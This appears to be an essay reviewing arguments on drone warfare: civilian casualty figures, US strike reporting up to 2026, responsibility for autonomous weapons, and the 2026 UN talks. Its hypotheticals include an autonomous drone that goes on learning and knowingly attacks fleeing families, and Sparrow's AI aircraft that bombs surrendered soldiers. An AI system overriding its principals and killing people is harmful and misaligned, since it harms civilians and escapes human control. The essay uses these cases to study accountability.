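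Braun and Brunstetter's *Rethinking the Criterion for Assessing CIA-targeted Killings* (2013) disputes the claim that the CIA's strikes are proportionate. American officials had said that drones killed terrorists while keeping the risk to noncombatants low. Archambault, drawing on a later chapter by Brunstetter and Arturo Jimenez Bacardi, reports Braun and Brunstetter's finding that a high proportion of targeted killing strikes kill civilians, higher than with other weapons.

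That finding is strong evidence against the claim that drone strikes are harmless to bystanders, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a drone is the best weapon for a given attack. Most American drone strikes in Pakistan hit houses, where families are likely to be present, and a bomber attacking the same houses might have killed more people. A fair test would compare different weapons used against similar targets.

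Gregory's point that seeing a scene is different from understanding it helps to explain why good cameras did not prevent these deaths. Van der Linden gives an example from the memoir of Matt Martin, an early Predator pilot. Martin was watching some men crouching in a circle in a park in Sadr City, Baghdad. He could see their cigarettes glowing in his infrared camera, but he did not know who they were. They were joking and holding hands, yet he toyed with the idea that they were a terrorist cell and hoped that one of them would pull out a rocket launcher. Gregory also argues that distance does not make crews detached, and Martin writes of crying with American soldiers he was watching when they lost a comrade. Such sympathies may be one reason why crews watching over friendly troops misjudge what they see.

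Drones can kill fewer civilians per strike than bombers and still kill more in total if a government uses them often enough. In a hypothetical example, a government's bombers kill an average of 1 civilian per strike, so 10 strikes kill 10 civilians. The government then switches to drones, which kill an average of 0.4 civilians per strike. At 25 strikes, the total is again 10 deaths, and any further strikes raise it above the original level. In general, total harm rises if the number of strikes grows by a larger factor than the harm per strike falls (2.5 in this example).

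The Bush administration carried out 51 drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2008. The Obama administration carried out 128 in 2010, the peak year, by the Bureau's count, which is slightly higher than Jeangène Vilmer's. Those strikes killed between 89 and 197 civilians, or at least 0.7 per strike. The 13 strikes in the first eight months of 2015 killed between two and five civilians, or at most 0.4 per strike. So the greater care of later years did not lead to more attacks, at least in this campaign.

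Even if the death toll fell, the strikes might not be proportionate, because proportionality also depends on what they achieved. Archambault finds it "particularly jarring" that Schulzke credits drones with greater proportionality while leaving out whether they can achieve a given objective. There are reasons to doubt that they always do. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to set off a car bomb in Times Square in 2010, cited drone killings in Pakistan as his justification. In 2015 four former drone operators wrote to President Obama that killing innocent people helped terrorists recruit. A defender of drones needs evidence that the campaign succeeded, even though these examples are too slight to show that it failed.

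### American casualty reporting since 2016

The United States briefly had a rule much like the one Schulzke wanted. Obama signed Executive Order 13732 on 1 July 2016, about four months before the book came out. Section 3 required the Director of National Intelligence to publish an annual count of American strikes on terrorist targets outside areas of active hostilities, with estimates of the combatants and noncombatants killed. JURIST's *Trump signs order lifting reporting requirements for airstrikes in noncombat conflict zones* (2019) says the 2017 report listed one civilian death. The Trump administration released no count in 2018, according to NBC News' *Trump cancels Obama policy of reporting drone strike deaths*.

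On 6 March 2019, Trump (2019) revoked section 3 of Obama's order in *Executive Order 13862* but left the rest in force. He pointed out that Congress already required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties. But that law covers only military operations, so the CIA and other agencies no longer had to have their strikes included in the reports, as Fortune (2019) explained.

Congress brought back part of the requirement later that year. Section 1723 of the defense act for 2020 required an annual report on strikes outside areas of active hostilities and the deaths they caused, but only until 2022. In June 2023, Representative Jason Crow proposed extending the requirement to 2027 and making the unclassified version of the report public (Crow 2023, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10*).

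The main official account in 2026 is the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties. The edition covering 2025 was due on 1 May 2026 and reached Congress on 10 August. In it, the Pentagon counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three airstrikes in Yemen that April, compared with two killed and two injured in 2024. It lists another 15 incidents in Yemen and three in Somalia as still under assessment. Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, say the military has still not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

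The report does not separate drones from crewed aircraft or give the number of strikes the military carried out, so readers cannot work out deaths per drone strike. It also leaves out the people killed in the boat attacks, as CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes. The command responsible for those attacks found no 2025 incident in which it had probably harmed civilians, and the report refers readers to the military's definitions of "civilian" and "combatant".

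The government has also cut the staff who would help enforce rules like Schulzke's. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had shrunk from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. In *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, Senator Jack Reed accuses Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of pushing out senior military lawyers and boasting about discarding "stupid rules of engagement".

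This history supports van der Linden's doubt that governments will follow rules, but it doesn't make a treaty seem more promising, since a government that won't publish a count of its strikes is unlikely to give up drones. It also suggests that regulators should prefer laws to executive orders. Trump ended Obama's reporting requirement on his own, but the law still requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year, even if its reports are late and incomplete.

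## Deciding whether to allow autonomous drones

Schulzke wrote his rules for drone attacks with human crews in mind. In chapter 6 he turns to autonomous drones, which could select and attack targets on their own.

Schulzke described autonomous drones as "largely speculative" and expected them to take many forms. Because their future was uncertain, he wanted governments to judge each design separately and to scrutinize new machines more closely as they became more autonomous. He thought a design might be worth deploying on a limited basis and evaluating if it had the technical characteristics to improve compliance with just war norms. He thought governments should prohibit designs that had inadequate safety protocols or lacked the characteristics needed to comply with those norms.

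Schulzke does accept some bans. He generally opposes banning drones because a ban would give up their moral advantages, but an autonomous drone that cannot tell soldiers from civilians does not have those advantages.

Schulzke's two conditions don't cover every design. An army might want a drone that complies with just war norms only about as well as a human crew does, because it is cheap or keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. That drone would not qualify for a limited deployment, since it would not improve compliance, but it would not clearly fall under the prohibition either. Not deploying it fits Schulzke's argument better, since he defends drones mainly on the grounds that they can benefit bystanders.

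A limited deployment would also test the weapon on bystanders living beneath the drone, who never agreed to take part in the test or the war.

### Inevitability, immorality and malfunction

Schulzke organizes the chapter around five questions: whether autonomy is inevitable, whether it is inherently immoral, what to do about malfunctions, who is responsible for what the machines do, and whether they could follow absolute rules of engagement.

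The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives several reasons to expect autonomous weapons. Some kinds of combat, especially in the air, may come to require decisions faster than humans can make them. The link between a weapon and its human overseer is also an obvious target. Once one country has weapons that can operate without that link, every other country will have a strong incentive to build them. Governments will therefore be under pressure to build autonomous weapons, though they won't necessarily give in. This pressure is a problem for judging designs one at a time, because a country that carefully approves one good design may push its rivals to field worse ones.

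Schulzke's approach of judging designs case by case assumes that autonomy is not immoral in itself. If it were, no technical feature could make an autonomous drone acceptable. Enemark, by contrast, treats violence that people delegate to machines as a moral category separate from war and policing.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a May 2026 chapter from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, Lukas Filler defends a position closer to Schulzke's. Some critics say that the usual justification for foreseen but unintended civilian deaths cannot apply to a machine, because a machine cannot intend anything. Filler replies that a rifle does not intend anything either, and that the intention belongs to the person who authorizes the attack. He adds that a commander who refuses a well-constrained AI system that would have spared civilians is also to blame for their deaths. This resembles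 Strawser's argument for a duty to use drones and has the same weakness, since it depends on evidence that the system would spare civilians.

Malfunction includes cases where an algorithm works as its designers specified but picks out the wrong people. Filler describes one that learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile, when the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian activity in the countryside. Safety protocols that detect faults would miss this error. A government following Schulzke would have to approve a design for a particular kind of place and enemy, and repeat the evaluation before using it elsewhere.

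### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

A responsibility gap exists when a machine does wrongful harm and no one can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons would create such a gap, and that this alone makes using them unethical.

He starts by claiming that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, since courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals.

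Sparrow then imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did the same, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime.

Sparrow considers whom they could charge instead:

- **The designers** are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and then the buyer took on the risk. And a machine that learns from experience may make choices its designers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do.
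- **The commander** accepted a risk by sending the weapon, as an artillery officer does when shells may land off target. Sparrow allows that this may be a good enough comparison if the weapon is merely unpredictable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander is taking the blame for someone else's decision.
- **The machine** could be responsible only if people could punish it, and punishment requires that it suffer in a way that people find morally compelling. Sparrow doubts that any machine ever will. If one did, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

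Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. He thinks it would be unfair to commanders if an army declared them responsible for what the weapons do.

Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than its title suggests. He says a missile that pursues a target on its own after launch raises no new ethical question. He also accepts that requiring a human operator to approve each attack would avoid the problem for some time, though he expects armies to drop the requirement. Even while the requirement is in place, an operator who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe may be approving a decision the computer has in effect already made.

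### Schulzke's reply and a misidentified convoy

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013), Schulzke answered Sparrow by arguing that the military chain of command already divides responsibility among people at different levels and limits how freely each of them can act. If autonomous weapons operate inside that system, their creators and their military and civilian superiors can share responsibility for what the weapons do.

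An invented case shows where the two disagree. A commander sends an autonomous drone to destroy enemy fuel trucks on a country road at night. The drone mistakes six trucks carrying families out of a besieged town for a fuel convoy and destroys them. The manufacturer had warned that about 2 percent of the drone's attacks in desert trials hit the wrong vehicles. A review board had approved the drone because of those trials, and the defense minister had allowed commanders to use it without anyone confirming each target.

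Sparrow's argument does not imply a responsibility gap here. The drone made a mistake, and his comparison with artillery covers mistakes, so the commander is responsible for sending it. The manufacturer disclosed the weakness, and nobody needs to punish the drone.

Schulzke would reply that several parties share the blame. The manufacturer would be responsible for the quality of its trials, and the review board for approving a drone for country roads after seeing results only from a desert. The commander would be responsible for choosing a road that refugees might use, and the minister for dropping human confirmation. This seems a better account than blaming the commander alone, because each of them could have prevented the deaths.

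In a variant of this case, the drone has kept learning during weeks of operations. It recognizes the families and attacks anyway, because it has calculated that burning trucks will block the road to enemy supplies. This is close to Sparrow's own example, and he would say that neither the manufacturer nor the commander controlled the decision. On Schulzke's view, the people who approved a weapon that would keep changing after its trials are still to blame, as are those who sent it to a road with civilians on it. But they are to blame for taking a reckless risk, which is a lesser wrong than deliberately killing families. When a soldier commits a war crime, his superiors may share the blame, but most of it is his. Schulzke needs to explain who bears that share when the attacker is a drone, which cannot be blamed.

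### Whether shared responsibility is enough

Even the simpler version of the case raises a problem for sharing responsibility. If the drone is wrong in 2 percent of attacks, a force that carries out 200 attacks should expect about four mistakes like this one, even when everybody follows procedure. The commander can point to the review board's approval, the board to the manufacturer's figures, and the manufacturer to its warning. This is the weakened sense of responsibility that van der Linden sees in "bureaucratic killing", except that here no crew member fired the weapon.

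Filler shares Schulzke's confidence in the chain of command but worries about how people will use it. He argues that any accountability gap comes from institutions' choices, not the technology. Computer outputs and confidence scores can work as a "moral car wash" that lets leaders feel that a killing was technically authorized and not really theirs. Senior leaders can claim they knew too little, which pushes the blame down to operators who had no practical chance to intervene. He also warns against treating a good record of events as accountability, since the drone's logs might show exactly why it attacked the convoy without anyone being held responsible.

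Schulzke's remedy is to hold commanders strictly responsible for what autonomous drones do. The US Navy relieves a captain of command for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin when it happened. Sparrow would object that it is unfair to punish people for what they could not control. But losing a post is much less severe than being convicted of a war crime, and the captain accepted the terms when she took command. The example is a good reason to think that commanders can be held responsible for autonomous drones, but not that a court could convict them of murder.

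The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who counts Schulzke among those who would distribute responsibility, bases a commander's responsibility on control, which Sparrow denies the commander has. A commander does not control which truck the drone targets, but usually does control whether, where and for how long it flies. The better the commander can foresee what the drone will do, the more that control matters.

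Filler says commanders cannot use a system ethically or legally unless they can reliably understand how it will behave in a given setting. This condition would rule out the drone that kept learning, and it would fit well among Schulzke's grounds for prohibition. Shared responsibility could then be enough for the remaining drones, as long as one named person has to accept the known error rate for a particular operation before it begins. Without such a person, the families might learn how the system worked but not who decided that its mistakes were acceptable.

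### Absolute rules of engagement

Filler rejects the argument that an autonomous drone, which would not break a rule out of fear or anger, might be even better suited than a human crew to the absolute targeting rules Schulzke wants. He writes that this argument confuses consistency with morality, and that although machines do not seek revenge, they also cannot recognize mercy.

How much an absolute rule helps depends on what the drone must recognize to follow it. A drone could reliably obey an order not to fire within 500 metres of any hospital on a list. But an order never to attack civilians would not have protected the families in the simpler convoy case, because the drone did not identify them as civilians. Requiring a person to confirm every vehicle might have saved them, but then the drone would no longer be attacking autonomously.

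### Autonomous weapons and American policy in 2026

Autonomous drones are no longer largely speculative. Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have been used a few times in conflict zones but are not yet widespread, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* that more than 100 countries have cited AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But "AI-powered" is broader than "autonomous", since it can include software that only suggests targets to a person. Neither report identifies a particular attack in which a drone chose whom to kill.

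The United States has had something like Schulzke's case-by-case review since 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version required autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials had to approve many designs before development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the review if the military need was urgent. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. This disagreement is a serious weakness in a review system because the definition determines which designs are reviewed.

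The Pentagon is now trying to move faster. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, an internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as its start date. Creating the command requires legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They describe its mission as quickly building large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons. Many of these may still have human pilots, so the plan is not evidence that the United States will let machines choose their targets.

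Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth has also issued guidance to reform the Pentagon's long approval process for counter-drone weapons. A mistake by a weapon aimed at a drone is less likely to kill someone than a mistake by one aimed at a truck, so the case for faster approval is stronger for these weapons. Faster approval here would be a poor precedent for drones that attack people.

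### The UN talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on binding rules, and the convention's review conference that November was the main chance to meet it.

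In October, 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for a binding agreement, and the United States largely preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with international humanitarian law. This account comes from a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

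The conference opened on 16 November and ran past its Friday deadline into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the draft at about two that morning committed states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the other phrase had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) also reported that Russia was stalling and that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

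States now have until 2028 to work out a possible accord, and they have not committed to making it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

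The phrase that Russia objected to is close to Schulzke's proposal to prohibit some autonomous drones and restrict the use of others. A treaty on those lines would have stopped short of the blanket ban he opposes. It could, for example, have prohibited weapons that keep learning after their trials and left governments to judge other designs one by one.

### Judging designs that keep changing

Without a treaty on autonomous drones, each state reviews its own weapons. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but they carry out the checks themselves and need not publish the results. A defense ministry that has paid for a drone and fears falling behind its enemies is not impartial when it reviews that drone.

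Software updates make the task harder because they can change how a drone identifies targets without changing how it looks. Approval of a model would therefore have to lapse whenever an update affected targeting. Reviewers could repeat a standard set of tests after each update, but these are likely to become a formality if there is pressure to deploy quickly.

Schulzke's limited deployments would also have to be fairly large to show much about how often a drone makes mistakes. If a drone hits the wrong target in 2 percent of its attacks, and each attack is independent of the others, it has about a 36 percent chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of getting through 50 attacks without a mistake. A government could easily take that record as proof of safety, but it would need about 150 attacks without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the true error rate was below 2 percent. A trial small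 enough to limit the danger to civilians may therefore be too small to show whether the drone is safe. Simulations and test ranges can supply more cases, but good results in them may not carry over to a war, as Filler's example of the algorithm trained in cities shows.

Outsiders could not check the results of such a trial from the Pentagon's annual casualty report, which does not even count drone strikes separately. For case-by-case judgement to work, a government would need to publish the number of attacks and mistakes for each design and let reviewers outside the armed forces ground that design.
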